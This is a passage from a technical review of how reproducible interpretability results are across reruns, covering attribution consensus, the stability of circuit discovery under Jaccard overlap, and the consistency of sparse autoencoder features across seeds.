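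With enough models and a rule for ties, the consensus ranking is reproducible. It shows which features tend to matter in the models that this training procedure produces from this data. That may be what a medical researcher needs when looking for measurements that predict cancer, but someone whose loan application was rejected wants to know what the deployed model did.

Caraker and colleagues simulated this case with 25 credit models and five correlated income features. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the researchers consulted. The consensus gave every applicant a stable main reason. But only one model made the decision, and the consensus reason may have played little part in it.

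A large enough consensus would reliably rank worst perimeter above worst area, although about 44% of individual models rank them the other way. The same problem came up with TCAV, where a significant mean could hide runs that pointed in opposite directions. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values beside the consensus, with a warning that the order may change after retraining.

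### The rerun ceiling

Before concluding that two models rely on different inputs, a researcher needs to know how much each model's scores vary between repeated runs. An early version of this check comes from a dispute over attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each word. Critics had argued that attention cannot explain a prediction, because very different weights can lead to the same output. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) retrained eight models with new seeds to measure how much the weights would differ by chance. The weights hardly changed on sentences from film reviews. On hospital records used to predict diabetes, they varied widely for patients without the diagnosis, which made the critics' alternative weights less surprising there.

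In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) quantified agreement between attributions to test whether explanations of an open language model can stand in for explanations of a closed one. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, and recorded how far each deletion moved the model between "true" and "false". Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation between these attributions was 0.451.

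Some of the shortfall from 1 could be noise, since a hosted model may give slightly different probabilities for the same request. To check, the team ran every model five times. The open models they ran themselves gave exactly the same scores each time. Attributions correlated between runs at 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1.

If each measured score is a repeatable signal plus independent noise, the squared correlation between two models cannot exceed the product of their rerun correlations, even if their signals match perfectly. The ceiling for these two models is 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913. Dividing each pair's result by its ceiling raised the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so rerun noise explains almost none of the disagreement between models.

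Chlenski and colleagues also estimated a floor for agreement by shuffling one model's attributions among sentences with the same position and role in the prompt, matching on the correct answer and both models' answers. The median agreement after shuffling was 0.175, mainly because deleting the question pushes any model away from its answer. For sentences in the reading passage alone, the floor was 0.017 and the observed agreement was 0.404, so these sentences are a better test of whether two models use the same evidence.

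GPT-4o's ranks were less repeatable than its scores because many sentences had almost no effect. The ranks correlated at only 0.869 between repeats, which is the relevant figure for a researcher who wants to publish a full ranking.

Repeated runs made close together may also not reveal a change in the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite returned identical outputs in all five runs, so the rerun correlation was perfect. The correlation with a run from about two months earlier was 0.925, because the hosted service had changed in the meantime.

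## Circuits in language models and the proposed 0.8 overlap bar

Feature attribution scores each input. Circuit discovery scores the connections inside a model, then keeps those above a cut-off as the circuit. Connections just above and just below the cut-off may have almost the same score, so circuits can vary between runs much more than the scores do. The suggested minimum overlap of 0.8 also comes from circuit research.

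### Scoring, averaging and cutting

One standard test is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". The researcher pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one that replaces the second "Tom" with a third name, so the sentence no longer favours "Anna".

The researcher treats the model as a network of components. In GPT-2 small, these are the input, 144 attention heads (which move information between words), 12 MLP blocks (which process the information at each word) and the output. Information flows from earlier components to later ones along 32,491 connections called edges.

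Each edge needs a score. In activation patching, the researcher runs the clean prompt again but makes one edge carry the value it had on the corrupted prompt:

score of edge *e* = output with *e* patched − clean output

The output is a number, such as the model's preference for "Anna" over "Tom". If patching an edge lowers that preference from 3.0 to 2.2, the edge scores −0.8.

Exact patching is slow. Méloux and colleagues count two passes through the model for every edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million passes for 100 prompts on GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that activation. The estimate fails if the edge's effect levels off, because the slope at the clean prompt is then close to zero even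 though patching the edge would change the output. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts.

The researcher then averages each edge's score over all the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages, ignoring the sign.

EAP-IG has no random steps of its own, so the same prompts and settings give the same circuit every time. Comparing runs with different seeds is informative only if the seed determines which prompts the researcher uses.

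The final cut magnifies small changes in the edge scores. Suppose the circuit keeps the 100 highest-scoring edges. If 80 edges score well above the cut-off and another 40 are nearly tied for the last 20 places, two runs will share the 80 clear edges and about 10 of the tied ones, giving a Jaccard index of 90/110, or 0.82. If only 40 edges are clear and 120 are nearly tied for the other 60 places, two runs will share about 70 edges and the index falls to 0.54. In both cases the average scores may have changed by only a few per cent between runs.

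Changes of that size are normal. In the exact scores that Méloux and colleagues computed, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically half its mean, so an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which raises the standard error above 10%. Reducing it to 5% would then take more than 400 prompts.

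### Reruns with different prompts

Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG to search for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than the first.

They varied the prompts in three ways. For the bootstrap, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one with replacement, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They also generated fresh datasets, and they paraphrased the prompts (except for agreement, where the prompts were too simple). The mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was:

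| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh data | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Llama Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
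| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The mean overlaps don't show how much individual pairs of circuits varied. GPT-2 small gave the same agreement circuit on every resample. For Llama on IOI, the bootstrap mean overlap was 0.39 with a standard deviation of about 0.33, so some pairs were nearly identical while others had almost nothing in common.

In theory, circuits should vary about as much between fresh datasets as between bootstrap resamples of the same size, because both involve sampling noise. Yet the bootstrap gave the lowest overlap. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism survives changes in the prompts, but this doesn't explain why fresh datasets gave higher overlap. Something else probably differed between the experiments. On IOI, for example, the bootstrap circuits for Llama gave a different answer from the full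 model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from fresh data. The gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is therefore weak evidence about which kind of variation matters more.

### Reruns with different settings

Changing the method while keeping the data fixed can matter even more. For Llama Instruct on Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings and compared each circuit with the most central one. One circuit had an overlap of only 0.086. It came from the same EAP-IG method, but combined scores using the median instead of the sum and patched with activations from corrupted prompts instead of average activations.

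The circuit sizes help to explain this figure. The central circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, so their Jaccard index could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. An index of 0.086 means that they shared three edges. Changing only the kind of patching gave a circuit of 16 edges with an index of 0.571, or 16/28, so all 16 were in the central circuit. That change only removed edges, and the switch to the median replaced most of those that remained.

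The 28-edge circuit disagreed with the full model on 19% of prompts, and the 10-edge circuit disagreed on 20%. A researcher who checked only how well the circuits reproduced the model's answers would have had little reason to prefer either.

### What 0.8 requires

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean pairwise Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. The bar is tentative, and researchers can still publish, with caveats, a circuit that misses it. In Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap experiments, only GPT-2 small on the agreement task passed.

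If two circuits each have 100 edges and share *k* of them, their Jaccard index is *k*/(200 − *k*). Reaching 0.8 takes 89 shared edges, while 0.561 corresponds to about 72. Two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small would share 0.3 edges on average, for an index of about 0.0015, so a circuit can fall well below the bar and still contain much repeatable structure.

The 0.8 bar is stricter for small circuits. Replacing one edge in a circuit of 100 leaves an index of 0.98, but replacing one edge in a circuit of eight leaves 7/9, or 0.78. Two circuits of equal size with fewer than nine edges therefore reach 0.8 only if they are identical. Some of the Llama circuits for IOI were this small.

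Differences in circuit size also lower the Jaccard index. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which describes a way of training models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, reports both this index and the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger. Across three seeds, the median index for IOI was 0.53 and the median share was 0.93. Most of the smaller circuit had recurred, which is not clear from the index alone.

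A high index can be just as misleading if the researcher compares whole components instead of edges. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 when EAP-IG selected the top tenth of components. The circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. Two runs on IOI could easily pass 0.8 in this setting by finding components that the model uses for almost everything. A better test would compare the agreement between runs on one task with the agreement between runs on different tasks.

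Researchers often use far fewer than 100 resamples. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, measures stability with three. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, reports overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0, also from three runs. Suppose a method finds one circuit on 80% of datasets and a completely different one on the other 20%. The true mean index is 0.68, but three runs agree perfectly 52% of the time. (Settling a result close to 0.8 is harder still, and the cost of doing so is a matter for the choice of threshold.)

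### A better estimator and separate templates

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of the instability to EAP-IG itself. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the average slope. The result is inaccurate if the activation changes most where the slope is small.

In an example from their proof, the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in three equal steps. One edge's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while the slope is 1, 0 and 1, so the edge contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67. EAP-IG instead multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 1.11. A second edge's activation rises by 1 in every step with a constant slope of 1/3, so it contributes 1, and EAP-IG scores it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the weaker edge first.

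Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies the slope in each step by the change in that step and adds up the results. They proved that this always ranks edges correctly when the edges' contributions add up, as in the example. Real networks are more complicated, and the theorem does not cover variance. An estimator can make the same mistake on every sample of prompts, so correcting that mistake may not make circuits more stable.

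To test stability, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found circuits in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. The overlap between circuits from different samples was higher with CEAP than with EAP-IG, or about the same. They also measured how well the circuits reproduced the models' behaviour, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary circuit would have perfect overlap. CEAP had no consistent advantage on this second measure.

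They ran these tests separately for each template, a fixed sentence pattern with slots for different words. When they instead compared circuits for individual agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

The prompts "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" both need a verb that agrees in number with its subject, but their circuits, with 712 and 754 edges, had a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model assigned the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one. With only the first prompt's circuit active, it assigned the wrong form 0.22 more.

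If a model uses different circuits for different templates, averaging over a mixture of templates produces a circuit that depends on the mixture. This cannot fully explain the earlier results, because Greater-Than, which normally uses a single template, had some of the lowest bootstrap overlaps in the Llama models. Paraphrasing also left the circuits found by Méloux and colleagues far from disjoint. Their results may differ from those of Wu and colleagues because they averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared single prompts with quite different grammar.

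Testing each template separately makes agreement between runs easier to reach but narrows the claim. A circuit that recurs across samples of "The senators like to…" is a finding about that sentence pattern, and the researcher has to test other patterns before claiming to know how the model handles subject-verb agreement. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. That may be a useful way to sort prompts, but circuits within a task would then agree by definition.

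### Keeping only the parts that recur

Another response to instability is to leave the unstable parts out of the circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete examples at random from a dataset, run an existing discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a component or edge only if they are confident that its probability of being selected exceeds a threshold. They exclude it if they are confident that it is absent, and otherwise they abstain, which also leaves it out.

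This gives a guarantee against small changes to the dataset. In their main image experiments, each image had a 60% chance of deletion and the threshold was 95%. If one image is replaced, the new image is kept in only 40% of runs, so it can change the result in at most 40% of them. A component that had appeared in more than 95% of runs must still appear in more than 55%. With two replacements, at least one new image is kept in 64% of runs, and the component could appear in fewer than half. With these settings, the guarantee therefore covers one edit. In general, it covers *r* edits as long as 1 − *p*^*r* is at most τ − 0.5, where *p* is the deletion probability and τ the threshold.

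According to the theorem in the paper, the method will make the same decision about the component after the edit, but the proof shows only that the component keeps its majority. A component that fell to 56% would still have a majority, but it would miss the 95% threshold and drop out of the circuit.

Anani and colleagues also tested the method on GPT-2 small, where the certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary EAP-IG circuits and had 38% to 75% fewer edges. Some of these certificates cover 42 or more edits to a set of 100 prompts, using a deletion probability of 99%. At that rate a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. Because of these empty runs, the prompts alone could not make an edge appear in 85% or 90% of runs, so these certificates are hard to interpret without knowing how the code treats empty datasets.

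The most striking stability figure, a mean overlap of 0.973 across 40 seeds, comes from image classifiers on 100 ImageNet categories. The images for each category stayed the same, and the seeds only changed which images each of the 1,000 runs deleted. With that many runs, a selection probability near 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so two seeds should nearly always reach the same decision. The figure therefore doesn't show that the problem Méloux and colleagues found has been solved. The 0.561 comes from single runs on resampled prompts, so a fair comparison would require repeating the entire certification on resampled data.

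Anani and colleagues did something close to this by finding circuits again on altered images, such as blurred ones. Certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap with the original circuits than uncertified ones. On images of objects outside the classifier's categories, the overlap varied widely for both.

Resampling also added little computing time in their implementation, which computes each image's scores once and repeats only the averaging and selection. A single run took 1.0 second, and 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds. The same shortcut should work for EAP-IG, so computing time is a poor reason to stop at three resamples.

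None of this covers the analyst's choice of settings. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) addresses one such choice, the pruning thresholds, by pruning the same graph with several pairs of thresholds and keeping the edges that survive every time. With nine pairs, the mean overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.33 in a Gemma model and 0.35 in a Llama model. The comparison is informative only if the thresholds prune in different ways. When each setting was stricter than the last, the edges common to all of them were exactly those of the strictest circuit on every prompt.

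### Different edges, same behaviour

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits did the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the beginning of that sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They used words from four frequency bands and a mixed control set, and found 75 circuits in five Pythia models.

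The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but each worked about as well on the other frequency bands as on its own. Edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Repeated runs within one band also produced circuits with different edges but no reliable difference in function.

Redundancy can produce this result. The discovery method here, ACDC, removes edges one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output too much. Suppose two edges carry the same signal and either is enough. ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. A slight change in the data can change which one it keeps, so two runs may keep different edges from this pair and still capture the same computation.

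A 0.8 bar would reject many such circuits. That is right if the claim is that the model relies on these particular edges, but too strict if the claim is only that they are sufficient for the task. A researcher can test the weaker claim by running each circuit on the prompts that produced the other. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows why the overlap figure cannot replace this test. Two circuits for variants of one task had a Jaccard index of 0.46. On the first variant's prompts, its own circuit had a faithfulness of 93% and the other circuit had 39%. On the second variant's prompts, its own circuit had 108% and the other had 96%. (A score above 100% means that the circuit produced a larger effect than the full model.) The index is the same in both directions, so it could not have revealed that the first circuit transferred much better than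 the second.

What to compare between runs also depends on the intended use. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, built from circuits in Gemma-2-2B. Across two samples of data, the circuits for sycophancy had an edge overlap of 0.58, but the vectors built from them had an average cosine similarity of 0.97. The circuits for toxic text overlapped more, at 0.77, but their vectors were slightly less similar, at 0.90. If only the vector will be used, the agreement requirement should apply to the vector.

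In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes the idea that differing circuits are interchangeable. To test whether two competent analysts would give a regulator compatible accounts of the same model, he varied seven choices in circuit discovery for GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04, and only 1% of pairs exceeded 0.8.

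Differences in circuit size account for some of this disagreement. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. In 18% of all pairs, one circuit comes from each of these groups, so the index cannot exceed 0.001.

As evidence that the circuits also behave differently, Mahale reports that one circuit's success or failure on a prompt hardly predicted another's. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.015, where 1 is perfect. But two circuits that are each right 95% of the time and make unrelated mistakes have a kappa of zero while agreeing on about 90% of prompts. They could share the computation that produces the correct answers and differ only in what causes their errors. Running each circuit on the other's prompts, as Makou and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

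His results are more damaging to claims about where in the model the behaviour happens. About 48% of the circuits pointed mainly to the early layers and 44% to the late ones. Even among circuits of the same size, two analysts would disagree about the main group of layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. Fixing the seed, which here selected the prompts, barely helped. When the claim also included the circuit's size, fixing the seed lowered disagreement from 73.2% to 73.1%, while fixing the measure of circuit quality lowered it to 59.4%.

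## Sparse autoencoder features across seeds

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a new seed produces a new set of features, so a researcher has to match features between two runs before checking whether the runs agree. Comparing two circuit runs doesn't require this matching, because both select from the same list of edges, even if they keep different ones.

An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. At each token, a layer of GPT-2 small outputs 768 activations. A typical SAE turns them into 16,384 numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then back into 768:

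*z* = σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Here *h* is the original activations, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and σ sets most of the numbers to zero. Training brings *ĥ* close to *h*. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps only the *k* largest numbers. In a ReLU SAE, σ sets the negative ones to zero, and training adds a penalty on the total size of *z*.

Each entry of *z* is called a feature (not to be confused with an input feature such as an applicant's savings). Its row of *W*₁, the encoder row, determines when it fires. Its column of *W*₂, the decoder direction, is what it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the text on which it fires, such as the adverbs "often" and "sometimes".

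The seed sets the SAE's initial weights. Each run trains a new SAE, but the model being studied stays fixed, so variation between seeds counts as estimator randomness. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that when there are more features than dimensions, many different dictionaries can produce the same reconstruction, so two runs may learn different ones.

### Matching features by direction

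Feature 12 in one run does not generally correspond to feature 12 in another, so researchers usually match features by the cosine between their decoder directions. Many-to-one matching pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other run. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total cosine.

Suppose one run has separate features for lung cancer and skin cancer, while another has a single cancer feature with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.75 to them. Many-to-one matching counts both the lung and skin cancer features as matched. One-to-one matching pairs the single cancer feature with only one of them and leaves the other with a poor match. In practice the choice of method makes little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both and got sets of matched features with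 an overlap of 0.978.

The usual cut-off for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random directions would reach only about 0.15, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be luck. But matched directions can still differ substantially, because at the cut-off 51% of one direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

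### Shared features and average similarity

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M. They were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The paper counts a feature as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this test. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

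They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would have had no match. So some features recur reliably and others hardly ever do.

The unmatched features are often interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. Its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other run was 0.10. A single run therefore misses features that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

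The overlap fell as the number of features or *k* rose, and it increased with longer training. ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even when both had the same number of active features.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They argue that researchers should routinely report how well independent runs agree, because otherwise they may have to interpret every new SAE from scratch. Their measure, PW-MCC, is the average cosine over the best one-to-one matching:

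PW-MCC = (1/*F*) Σ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)|

where *F* is the number of features and *b*ᵢ is the partner of feature *a*ᵢ. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M reached 0.80.

This is consistent with the 42%, because PW-MCC is a mean cosine and the 42% is a pass rate. If every pair had a cosine of 0.69, PW-MCC would be 0.69 but no feature would pass at 0.7. PW-MCC also does not measure the encoder. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC for each type of SAE, so 0.80 is achievable when tuning for consistency but should not be expected from an SAE tuned for something else.

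The two papers' results do conflict on architecture, since TopK SAEs scored higher than ReLU SAEs on PW-MCC. One likely reason is that the ReLU SAEs had more features that rarely fired. These tend to match poorly, and each counts as much in the average as a feature that fires often.

SAEs can agree poorly across seeds even when their features are correct. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160. The SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but their average similarity to each other was only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that the spare features allow each run to pick a different but valid set. Part of the gap also arises because the 0.95 covers only the 80 best matches, while the 0.77 covers all 160 features. If 80 pairs average 0.95 and the other 80 average 0.59, the overall mean is 0.77. A gate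 based on the whole-dictionary average could therefore reject a run that had found every true feature, which is a good reason to judge features individually.

### How often each feature reappears

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active per token. All the runs used the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. A feature's reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 runs that contain a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if this probability was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05.

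The mean was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable and 38% were in between. A researcher with one rerun instead of 95 would therefore pass about three quarters of the features. Fewer than 1% of those would be unstable, but roughly a third would come from the middle group.

The proportions changed with the type of SAE, as these results for the same layer and dictionary size show. (Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each feature.)

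| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose on architecture. The ReLU SAE was more stable than the TopK SAE with nearly the same explained variance, although it used almost three times as many features per token. A researcher could make a gate easier to pass by lowering *k* from 80 to 32, which raises the stable share from 50% to 62% but worsens reconstruction. Longer training improves stability only up to a point, since about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

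To test how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted either *N* stable features or 4*N* unstable ones, chosen at random, from the reconstruction. They deleted more unstable features because these fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Deleting the unstable features barely changed the explained variance and had little effect on GPT-2's next-word predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Deleting a quarter as many stable features did much more damage.

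In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with another method. They weighted each feature by its mean squared activation, then matched the weights of one dictionary to those of another so that the total mismatch was as small as possible. In three small language models, the most active features, which held half of the total weight, accounted for 16–29% of the mismatch, while the least active, which held the last tenth, accounted for 28–40%. The disagreement between seeds is therefore concentrated in features with little activity.

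A gate on individual features would thus keep most of what matters for reconstruction. But average reconstruction is a poor guide to importance when an auditor is looking for something rare. A feature that fires on one token in a million adds almost nothing to explained variance, even if it marks the behaviour the auditor is worried about. Rare features are also less likely to pass the gate. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained, the average cosine similarity between runs was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent.

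### Different directions in the same subspace

A feature can fail to reappear even when both runs have found the same structure. Suppose a model stores some information in a plane, and each run covers that plane with three features 120 degrees apart. Three are enough, because any point in the plane is a sum of at most two of them with positive coefficients. One run has features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the other has them at 60, 180 and 300. The highest cosine between a feature from one run and a feature from the other is 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 rejects all six, even though both runs cover the same plane.

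Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are like this. They first showed that the mechanism can work in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and SAEs recovered them almost perfectly with every seed. The other 20 lay in one plane, and their counterparts in the SAEs reappeared only about 25% of the time.

In GPT-2, the effective rank of the unstable features, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions uses, was 59–65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable features. Substantial overlap between subspaces this large is expected by chance, because a random subspace with 65% of the dimensions captures 65% of a typical vector's squared length.

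There is stronger evidence that unstable features seem to come from a reproducible region of the activation space. The leading directions among one run's unstable features captured another run's unstable features well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run worked almost as well on other runs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7, whereas labelling every feature unstable would score below 0.2. This evidence does not show that every unstable feature is an arbitrary choice within that region, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it does.

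A later result fits this account poorly. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features with many close neighbours in their own dictionary were more stable in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m. They had expected these features to be less stable, because a crowded region leaves room for directions to rotate. Crowding was the best single predictor of stability among six statistics computable from one run. Together, the six gave an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

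Crowded features might have passed only because a neighbour in the other run happened to be close enough. To test this, Lim and colleagues compared when the features fired. Stable features and their matches fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was 0.03 or less. A match that passes the 0.7 threshold is therefore usually the same feature, at least in these SAEs. It is still unclear why the other features fail.

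A claim about a subspace can pass a reproducibility gate even when a claim about a single feature fails. One of the unstable features in GPT-2 fires on words that begin with "Tor". A gate on individual features would correctly exclude the claim that "Tor" is one of the model's basic units, but this doesn't mean the run found nothing reproducible there. The researcher could still report the subspace, provided that it matches across runs better than a random subspace of the same size. However, a subspace of several hundred dimensions has no simple description, and researchers usually train an SAE to get a description.

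Another option is to build a dictionary from the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. The brief training made some features less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

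### How the cut-off changes the verdict

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. For 67% of its features, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. At 50 million tokens the figures were 83% and 29%. The share of reference features that the 5-million-token SAE recovered, about two thirds or almost none, therefore depends on whether the matching rule includes the cosine threshold.

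Matching a feature to the same partner is too weak a rule. In one such pair, with an average cosine below 0.2, one feature fired on the word "average" and the other on mathematical formatting. The strict figures may also overstate how well features would match across new seeds. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both features have the same number in their dictionaries (1507 in one pair), which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent random weights.

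Lowering the similarity cut-off does not always raise the share of matching features by much. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable at *k* = 64 and 56% at *k* = 128, but only 3.4% at *k* = 256. When they replaced the 0.7 cut-off with one based on how similar unrelated features are at each *k*, the share of features with a match at *k* = 256 rose only to 13–15%, compared with 66–84% at the smaller values of *k*.

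For some purposes 0.7 is too low. Researchers often edit a model by deleting a feature, and they may assume that deleting its match from another run would have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models by deleting a feature, separately deleting its match, and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

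At the layer where the deletion happens, this error is

error = 1 + *q*² − 2*qcρ*

where *c* is the cosine between the decoder directions, *ρ* is the cosine between the two features' activations across the image, and *q* is the ratio of their overall sizes. The error is smallest when *q* = *cρ*, which gives 1 − *c*²*ρ*². If *c* is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if both features fire in exactly the same places. Getting it down to 0.25 takes a cosine of at least 0.87, and more if the features fire in different places.

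Later layers can change the error, but the results roughly matched this formula. In three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. In the worst of these, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed. No pair below that level passed in any of the three. Li fitted cut-offs to predict which pairs would pass and got 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder.

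Features from two runs can have identical decoder directions and still fail an agreement check, because they can activate on different inputs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a dictionary can look fairly stable across runs even when its activations are unstable.

A match can also be lopsided. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found a feature for words such as "mom" and "dad". This feature sent 99% of its weight to one feature in another run, but that weight made up only 55% of the second feature's total, so the second feature was also active in other contexts. Neither a single cosine nor the Jaccard index can show this asymmetry.

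### Scores for automatic descriptions

A feature that reappears in every run may still have the wrong label. Dictionaries are too large to label by hand, so a language model usually describes each feature based on examples of text that activate the feature. A second model then uses the description to predict where the feature activates in other text, and the accuracy of those predictions is the description's score.

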